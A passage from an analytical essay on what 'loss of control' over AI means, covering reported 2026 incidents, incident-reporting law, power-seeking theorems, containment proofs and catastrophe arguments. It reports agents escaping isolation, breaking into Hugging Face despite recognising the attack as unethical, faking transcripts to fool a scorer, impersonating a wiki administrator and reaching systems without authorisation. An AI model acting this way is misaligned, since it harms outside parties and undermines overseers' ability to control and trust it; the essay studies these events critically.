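Under Ying and colleagues' definition, OpenAI lost control three days before the attack. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so the first message one agent left for another was an unauthorised effect. The definition therefore covers all 1,200 or so agents on the message board, including the 500 that never attacked Hugging Face. It does not cover their attempts to open accounts there, none of which succeeded as far as OpenAI has observed.

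The early date is open to objection because the agents left their messages using only their ordinary permission to install software. OpenAI may have authorised the action without foreseeing this use of it. The agents' full instructions might settle whether the authorised set included the action. The same dispute doesn't arise for the attack itself, which the agents recognised as out of bounds.

Chin and colleagues' definition requires naming who lost control and over what. Hugging Face could not keep others out of its systems for up to three days. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking skills, but many of the agents tried to deceive the scorer instead. In the visa case, the State Department could still handle genuine applications as before. If anyone lost control, it was Anthropic, over one test. The same event can therefore be a loss of control for one party but not for another.

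The visa column includes "probably" because the public record is incomplete. Anthropic published few details of each case, partly because the organisations asked not to be named. Outsiders can't tell whether the model was told to stay off the live website or only to use the practice copy. If it ignored an explicit ban, Anthropic had failed to direct it. If nobody had mentioned the live site, a clearer instruction might have been enough, and Anthropic may still have been able to direct the model. Ying and colleagues' verdict doesn't depend on what the model was told, because Anthropic had not permitted the submission.

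Later in October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that includes another definition. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and thereby compromises limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. An event that only created a foreseeable risk of such an incident is a "near-miss". The definition of a control incident is close to Ying and colleagues', but it excludes actions caused primarily by an attacker's instructions and adds the word "significant". Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, but someone who considers 20 unprocessed forms insignificant could disagree, again without disputing any fact. The guidance doesn't apply to the Replit deletion, because it covers training and testing and Replit's agent was working for a customer.

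### The agency where nothing went wrong

The verdicts for the benefits agency are nearly the reverse of those for the other cases. The system never exceeded its permissions, so Ying and colleagues' definition does not apply at any point in the ten years. The system also meets the obedience condition. But it fails Carey and Everitt's caution condition, because stopping it would leave claimants without money. It also fails Chin and colleagues' requirement that people can sense what is happening and correct it.

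The Safety Report's definition is harder to apply. Officials can halt the system, which suggests that somebody still has control. But the glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a *desired* way, and these officials can't tell whether a change they order has made the decisions better or worse. On that stricter reading they have lost control, and regaining it could well be extremely costly because a generation of caseworkers would need retraining. For the same reason, it is unclear whether they can reliably "direct" the system in the EU Code's sense. The example stipulates all the relevant facts, so the disagreement can only be about what "control" means.

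In Stix and colleagues' scheme, the agency's case could rank above the Hugging Face attack. The agency pays out $100 billion over ten years. If 1.4 per cent of that went to the wrong people, and misdirected payments count as the cost, the total would reach the threshold for a bounded loss of control. California's law leaves open whether "loss of control" includes passive cases, so it is unclear whether a wrongful refusal that led to somebody's death would qualify. The question would probably never be raised, because nobody at the agency could recognise the refusal as wrong.

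### How the UN panel and OpenAI described the break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in as a security incident during a model evaluation. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account that rogue agents bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, described the same events in terms of loss of control. Its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines the term as a situation where humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This resembles the EU Code's wording, including the ambiguous "or". The panel found that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together: a misaligned goal, the capability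 to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and Bouke reads the brief as an early warning.

OpenAI's term and the panel's are compatible. Under the US guidance, a control incident is one whose source is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident is one whose target is a computer system, so one event can be both. But the choice of term affects what people try to fix, which is the main complaint of Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the panel treats the break-in mainly as an alignment failure, when OpenAI had failed to oversee its agents and their environment. They argue that this turns corporate misconduct into a technical puzzle and distracts from ordinary legal liability.

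METR's findings support part of each account. OpenAI made a mistake by giving supposedly isolated agents a shared tool that was not designed to keep its users apart. The panel agrees that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. But the agents also went ahead with something they recognised as unethical, and better isolation would have contained that tendency without removing it. The panel worries more that current training methods can give agents aims nobody intended. METR did not examine how training produced the behaviour, so the panel has to rely on other research for that claim. Part of this dispute is therefore about facts that investigators could still establish, and the rest is about who should be held responsible for the break-in, which cannot be settled by any definition of loss of control.

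### Was the break-in reportable?

In EU law, the duty to report depends on harm, and loss of control is not the test. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces the definition, which lists the results that make an incident serious:

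- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

OpenAI notified the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published in Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) cite that article in *AI Goes Off Script* but are less sure that the break-in was reportable, because it arguably caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

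The list of harms explains why later incidents could fall outside the duty. One could argue that the Hugging Face incident harmed property. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies it that way, although an AI system wrote the entry and it does not represent the OECD's official view. The visa applications damaged nothing. An agent that escaped from a test but did no harm would also fall outside the list, even if its behaviour was alarming.

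It is also uncertain whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. The main model in the attack was an internal one that METR's investigators could not query. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to unreleased models. If courts disagreed, an incident that involved only an unreleased model might not be reportable even if it did serious damage.

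Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the loss-of-control clause. The deception clause comes closer to applying, since the agents faked parts of their transcripts. But they were trying to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI's monitoring, and it is unclear whether the faking showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta find that no incident of this kind has clearly met the standard in California's law or in the similar laws that take effect in New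 York and Illinois in 2027. There is also no general US federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella.

So a company may have had to report the same event to the EU but not to California. The officials involved don't appear to dispute what the agents did, but their laws differ on what companies must report. A better definition of loss of control would change little in Europe, because the duty to report there does not depend on the term.

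The visa applications did much less harm than the other 2026 event but prompted the firmer American response. The White House's AI task force told Curi and colleagues that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this is "not optional", though it named no penalty. It described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The State Department official said that no system had been compromised or hacked. The word "fraudulent" has legal significance and usually implies an intention to deceive, but the public record does not show that the model or anyone at Anthropic had one.

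A duty to report also works only if the company notices what its agents have done. Anthropic did not discover the May application until late September. California's 15-day limit starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs would face fewer deadlines than one that checks them every night. GovAI recommends extending reporting to near-misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly. Hoefer warns that a candid account of which safeguards failed, and when the engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

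## Risk arguments that rest on theorems

Some arguments that people will lose control of AI rest on mathematical proofs. A proof shows what follows from its definitions, so it supports a claim about risk only if words such as "power" and "harm" mean the same thing in both. Two theorems show how much can depend on whether the meanings match. One is about agents that seek power, and the other is about containing a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human minds.

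### Power as an average over goals

In 2012 Bostrom argued that sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals, because the same means, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any end. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the agent's power in a state $s$ as the best value it could attain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

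$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward that an agent with reward function $R$ collects if it starts in $s$ and acts optimally. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward that comes one step later. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This measure depends on how much the agent can gain, whereas empowerment counts only how much it can influence.

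Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and then pick any of three other permanent outcomes. A computer gives each of the four outcomes a reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown only one outcome is available, so the expected best value is ½. An agent that stays on can take the best of three. The probability that all three rewards are below $x$ is $x^3$, so the expected best value is

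$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 3x^2\, dx = \tfrac34.$$

The formula for power gives these same two values, whatever the discount rate. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, three quarters of reward functions also favour staying on, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward and staying on leads to three of them. If staying on led to 999 outcomes, the share would be 99.9 per cent.

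The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn uniformly. A reward function might give shutdown 0.9 and the other three outcomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the outcomes. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), shows that in a toy environment much like this one, at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. The sequel also suggests that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps one reward function in a million.

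### Where the mathematics stops

The result about shutdown depends on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Rewards depend only on the current state.
- The agent acts optimally and cares about its average reward in the long run.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and it can also reach at least two other states where it could stay for ever. (With only one, the count could be a tie.)

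The sequel relaxes the third condition to cover agents that are far from optimal, such as one that samples a few plans at random and takes the best. This makes the result more general, but it also shows that the result comes from the number of outcomes in which the agent stays on, rather than a drive to survive. In the example, even an agent that ignored its rewards and picked one of the four outcomes at random would stay on three times in four, because three of them involve staying on.

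The model also contains no people. Shutdown is an option the agent can choose, and nobody requests it, so the model has no counterpart to Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, which concerns how a system responds to a request. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether or when this happens.

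An argument from the theorem to a permanent loss of control therefore needs several further steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| In environments of this kind, most rearrangements of any reward function favour staying on | Theorem |
| Trained systems pursue something like a reward function | Assumption about training |
| What they pursue is like a random pick from the rearrangements | Assumption about training |
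| A system that prefers to stay on will stop people from switching it off | Conjecture, since the model has no people |
| It will take so much power in the process that people can't regain control | Conjecture |

### Do trained systems resemble the agents in the theorem?

Turner later rejected the first assumption about training. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner writes of having "misdirected thousands of hours" to power-seeking theorems in the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. During training, a reward changes the system so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely, but the system does not necessarily come to want the reward. A child whose parents pay for piano practice may end up practising out of love for music or out of habit, rather than for the money.

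The mathematics still holds under this criticism. If a trained system ends up with another goal that ranks outcomes, the sequel's reasoning might apply to that goal. But then one has to know which goals training tends to produce, and one can't learn that by counting rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They added that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

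*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows how weak the inference from counting can be. Suppose you can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime has the highest value in three quarters of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, just as staying on does in three quarters of the rearrangements in the example above. But you don't help her by luck, because your upbringing did not pick your values at random from those 24 rearrangements. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making you more dangerous.

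In Thorstad's second example, engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. Thorstad calls this set Dreamland and imagines the agent counting sheep there. If Dreamland had 97 states and staying on still led to three outcomes, 97 per cent of the rearrangements would favour entering Dreamland. If agents really behaved that way, the danger would be absurdly easy to avert. If they would instead treat 97 ways of counting sheep as roughly the same, nobody can infer what they want from the number of states. This objection succeeds against the counting argument, because whoever builds the model decides how finely to divide the world into states.

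Thorstad also separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power may be useful for an agent's goals, that the agent may pursue it, and that the agent may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would be useful to nearly everybody, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The theorem concerns only how useful it is to keep options open.

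Thorstad's reasons for expecting AI systems to have similar scruples are less convincing. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every human a tumour for research in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

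The theorem may owe part of its influence to the word "power". *Dreams of AI alignment*, a post by Turner on "suggestive names", recalls an old complaint about programmers who label code "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then credit it with understanding or goals. "Power" carries a similar risk. If Turner and colleagues had called their quantity "average attainable reward", fewer readers might have mistaken the theorem for a result about domination.

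### What random goals would imply

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's goals are random, and considers what such an agent would choose. In a single decision between two acts, random goals are as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose that an agent that stays on ends up in one of its three outcomes by chance. Its expected reward is then the average of three random numbers, which is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it. The probability that the agent prefers to stay on falls from three quarters to one half, because it gains from having more outcomes only if it can choose among them later.

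Gallow finds that agents with random goals tend to favour acts that allow more choices later, leave less to chance and, in many cases, preserve their current desires. But an agent that favours having more choices later may still risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random goals will probably play.

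Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, although it contains some truth. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes part of what Gallow accepts, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

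*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the thesis. It defines power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on could get much the same result as being off by doing nothing.

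This argument compares what the agent can achieve in each situation rather than counting states, so the Dreamland objection does not apply. It is still an idealisation, because for an agent that cares about obeying, staying on and idle after an order to shut down is not the same outcome as being off. Tarsney largely leaves such preferences for later work, but expects that if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it.

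Most real choices involve trade-offs, which can make it unclear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. For example, an agent might have two options for influencing which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving each of the others at ⅙.

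| Agent | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Someone who knows nothing about their goals can't rank the options by power in a way that would predict their choices.

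The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Seeking such power would serve nearly any goal, unless the agent is already doing well by that goal or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. The theorem's relevance therefore depends partly on whether a single AI system could ever gain that much power, which no theorem answers. If AI agents act among many competing systems and institutions, Tarsney thinks the thesis might reveal little about how they will behave.

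Even then, an AI system can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could change the toppings just by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. The argument from an AI system's power to people's loss of control therefore depends on a conflict of goals, which the theorem does not establish.

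Tarsney also points out that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" offers only limited reassurance. Gallow and Thorstad give good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but they do not show that AI systems will be safe.

### Undecidability and containment

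Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that containment is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. The argument has four steps:

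1. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell, in a finite time, whether a program would harm people when run on a given input.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, if $T$ finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ halts on $I$.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker exists.

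Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input would include the state of the world. They conclude that no procedure can decide in every case whether the superintelligence will do harm.

The proof is correct, but it does not depend on harm. If the new program printed the letter A in step 2 instead of hurting someone, the same steps would show that no checker can always tell whether a program will print an A. Rice's theorem generalizes this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The proof does not depend on intelligence either, since an ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

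The theorem also rules out something narrower than containment in the everyday sense. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. The result depends on the second half of that requirement. A cautious operator could run only programs that come with a proof of safety. If the proofs covered the right property, this operator would never run a harmful program, but would sometimes refuse a harmless one that nobody could prove safe. The theorem shows that some mistakes are unavoidable, but not that they have to be dangerous.

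The theorem also does not prevent people from proving things about particular programs. Roman Yampolskiy considers powerful AI systems uncontainable for other reasons, but his *On Controllability of AI* notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". As an illustration, they describe the search for "busy beavers", the very small programs that write the most symbols before they halt, and mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration determined whether each five-state machine halts, using a computer-checked proof, although no general method can decide this for arbitrary programs.

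Undecidability also requires unlimited time. If an operator lets a system run for only an hour, a tester could in principle run a copy for the same number of steps and see what it does. But the tester would need an accurate simulation of the world, including how people would react. That is a much more serious practical problem than the halting problem, but Alfonseca and colleagues' proof rests on the halting problem.

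Predicting a system is different from controlling it. An operator can stop a program after ten minutes without knowing whether it would ever have finished. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, people who can halt a system still have control of it, however unpredictable it is. Prediction becomes essential only when stopping the system afterwards would be too late, either because its first harmful act would be irreversible or because it could disable the off switch. Those are the cases that worry people about a superintelligence, but the claim that such a system would create them needs support beyond the theorems.

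### What engineers can prove

Alfonseca and colleagues address the objection that engineers already prove programs correct. They answer that this technique, formal verification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. This claim is about the state of engineering and does not follow from the theorem, so it could become outdated as tools improve.

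*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic C compiler that its developers proved correct, among the main achievements of formal verification. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary compiler is correct, but CompCert's developers did not need one because they designed the program and its proof to fit each other.

AI could make such proofs much cheaper. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that people could then afford to verify much more software. People can trust a proof without trusting the language model that found it, because a small checking program will reject anything invalid and make the model try again.

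The properties that engineers can prove in this way are much narrower than human control. They might prove, for example, that no input can make a program crash with a memory error, but that program could still do enormous harm. Engineers can state this property completely in terms of the program and its memory. To prove that a hospital will keep control of the AI system that assigns its patients to wards, someone would first have to describe mathematically the staff, what they know and what they could still do without the system.

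Proofs could help with narrower parts of the problem, such as the small, verified shutdown component that Carey recommended. Engineers might also prove that the software guarding an agent's tools blocks any action not on the operator's list of permitted actions. That would prevent many unauthorised effects in Ying and colleagues' sense, but not those caused by actions the list permits. For example, a guard that allowed agents to install software would have let through the first messages in OpenAI's test, even with a rigorous proof.

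A theorem therefore supports a claim about loss of control only as far as its definitions match what people fear, and the same is true of theorems that offer reassurance. Carey and Everitt's proof about shutdown-instructable systems matches those fears more closely than the others, because its terms include a person and that person's request and welfare. Including welfare also makes the proof harder to apply, because someone has to estimate it first.

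## Risk arguments that rest on observed behaviour and scenarios

Many warnings about AI start from events rather than theorems. The incidents of 2026 suggest a short and tempting argument:

1. AI systems already escape human control.
2. Loss of control over AI is catastrophic.
3. So a catastrophe has begun or is near.

Both premises are true, but only if "loss of control" changes meaning between them. The first is true under Ying and colleagues' definition, which a single unauthorised effect satisfies. The second is true only if the term means something much worse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) uses it for a scenario in which AI systems seek power, though nobody intended them to, and become "the dominant actors on the planet", with people sidelined or dead.

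| Meaning of "loss of control" | Has it happened? | Is it catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent causes one unauthorised effect (Ying and colleagues) | Yes, often | Almost never |
| Rogue AI systems dominate the planet (Carlsmith) | No | Yes |

The conclusion follows only if both answers in the same row are "yes". Logicians call this mistake equivocation.

Critics of the argument often make the same mistake. One might say that loss of control is not catastrophic because the owner of the deleted Replit database got the data back. This reply uses a case of the weak meaning to deny a premise about the strong one. Another might say that no AI system has escaped control because people can still switch them all off, which uses the strong meaning to deny a premise about the weak one. Neither reply shows that the conclusion is false, though the original argument does not support it either.

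A definition of intermediate strength doesn't fix the argument. A loss of control as the UN panel defines it could be catastrophic, but it need not be, because the definition arguably fits the Hugging Face break-in, which was not catastrophic.

Worried researchers usually base their argument on more than the incidents alone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes how the incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress together led a number of researchers and industry leaders to think the risk of humanity losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing down. The acceleration matters because it gives a reason to expect later events to differ from those so far. Cotra also warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine or seize control.

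### The opposite mistake

The incidents did little lasting harm, but they were weak losses of control, so they are not grounds for dismissing the risk of a strong one.

Even a very large record of harmless behaviour has limits. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for more such incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe or worse.

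Suppose, generously, that the transcripts were independent of one another and that the search missed nothing. When an event happens in none of $n$ independent trials, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is about $3/n$. For events worse than the four incidents, this gives

$$\frac{3}{481{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{160{,}000{,}000}.$$

At that rate, about six such events would still occur in the next billion runs. The bound also applies only to models and conditions like those in the transcripts. A model that would seize power if it could, but is too weak to try, may produce the same harmless transcripts as one that never would.

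The oil company BP made a comparable mistake. Injury rates among its workers had been improving before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken those rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a low count of slips and falls was weak evidence that an explosion was unlikely. For the same reason, many small accidents need not mean that a large one is coming, so the example doesn't support the alarming argument either.

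A subtler way to dismiss an incident is to blame the circumstances. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports one of Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, which he has criticised: Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach the internet, but not what Claude did there. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

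### From rogue behaviour to rogue dominance

Carlsmith uses different terms for small events and for the catastrophe. An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Examples include resisting shutdown, seeking unauthorised resources, trying to escape from an operating environment and helping other AIs do such things. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AIs go rogue on such a large scale, and people and better-behaved AIs fail so badly to correct it, that the rogue systems end up with the power.

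By this standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went rogue, but the incident was not a loss of control. Loss of control would also require greater scale and failed correction, so an argument from such incidents to catastrophe has to explain how both would come about.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, but he takes the incidents seriously. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board, and posed as its administrator by registering a nearly identical name containing a Cyrillic letter. Carlsmith's definition can avoid Moody's objection, because an investigator can check what an agent did and what its designers had asked for without attributing feelings to it. "Power-seeking" is harder to check, because an agent may take extra access only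 to finish its task.

Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as losses of control. Suppose a country freely installs an AI government and later finds that it cannot remove the AI, which never goes rogue. This could be a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because nobody can regain control. It is not one under Carlsmith's definition, which requires that rogue systems hold the power. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment falls outside Carlsmith's definition for the same reason.

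Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that this kind of catastrophe could happen. The argument concerns systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as science or persuasion, can make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true.

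| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
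| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The argument avoids equivocation because it treats a very damaging episode and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes and uses a premise to link them. Even the damaging episode, at a trillion dollars, is about 700 times as costly as the threshold at which Stix and colleagues start to use the term "loss of control".

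Events have made some of the premises easier to accept. Companies now compete to deploy agents that plan, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first language model able to find a large number of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. If the first two premises are true and the other estimates stay the same, the total rises to about 10 per cent. The 2026 incidents also give some support to the two premises about unintended power-seeking, though at a far smaller scale than a trillion dollars.

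The incidents offer the least support for the premise that power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. A trillion dollars of damage would be an unmistakable warning. Governments could cut power to data centres, companies could withdraw the faulty models, and people would have other AI systems to help them. Carlsmith accepts that in typical scenarios anyone watching could see that something was going horribly wrong. People have a good chance of stopping a disaster they can see unfolding, and they did stop the agents in July 2026.

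The 2025 essay contains two replies. The first is that rogue systems need not coordinate, because they could fight and trade among themselves and still leave people without power. The second is that people may already have weakened their own ability to respond. AI systems can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if they do most of its security work, and they can coerce people more easily if they run the police and the army. A third reply is that the AI systems on people's side may come from the same training and share the same flaw. Nearly all the agents that had spent hours on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

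These replies show how correction could fail, but not how likely it is to fail, and the total depends heavily on that probability. If the first two premises are granted, lowering the probability from 40 to 5 per cent reduces the total from 10 to about 1 per cent, and raising it to 80 per cent increases the total to 20 per cent. The total therefore depends greatly on how much power people will have handed over by then.

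### A state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research expect AI capabilities to keep improving, and economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into higher-stakes work with wider permissions. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless people manage these pressures deliberately. In this state, AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

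Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, and so could what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to an AI system's goals. They think it unlikely that anyone will eliminate both, since it is hard to guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat for ever. They do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is, and a threat may not lead to an actual loss of control.

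Part of the argument is true by definition. If a state of vulnerability means that a trigger would be enough to cause a loss of control, then vulnerability plus a trigger does cause one. The premise that still needs support is that society will enter such a state. It is the weakest premise because whether it is true depends on the degree of loss in question.

Society may already be vulnerable to a bounded loss of control. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion, well above Stix and colleagues' threshold of $1.4 billion. The fault caused this damage without any AI, but nearly all the computers were running again within a week or so, and nobody has shown that an ordinary fault could disempower humanity. A random fault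 doesn't hide, copy itself or respond to a repair by trying something else. Vulnerability to expensive faults therefore doesn't show that a permanent loss is coming, because "loss of control" means something different in each case.

Stix and colleagues can reply that the state they describe includes far more dependence on AI than existed in 2024. If AI systems ran the power grid, scheduled the repair crews and handled the crews' communications, one fault could disable the means of fixing it. They recommend that anyone who deploys an AI system in a critical setting first check for such cascading failures. Such dependence makes a very severe malfunction conceivable, but misalignment remains the more plausible route to a permanent loss of control, since a system that works against repair can make a temporary failure last.

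Society might also refuse to enter such a state, just as regulators ground aircraft and close unsafe reactors despite the cost. Stix and colleagues allow that people might handle the pressures strategically, but current trends support their argument. They count AI research as a high-stakes setting, and another item on Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, is that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks.

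The word "eventually" also needs examining. If the chance of a trigger is the same every year, say $p$, then the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

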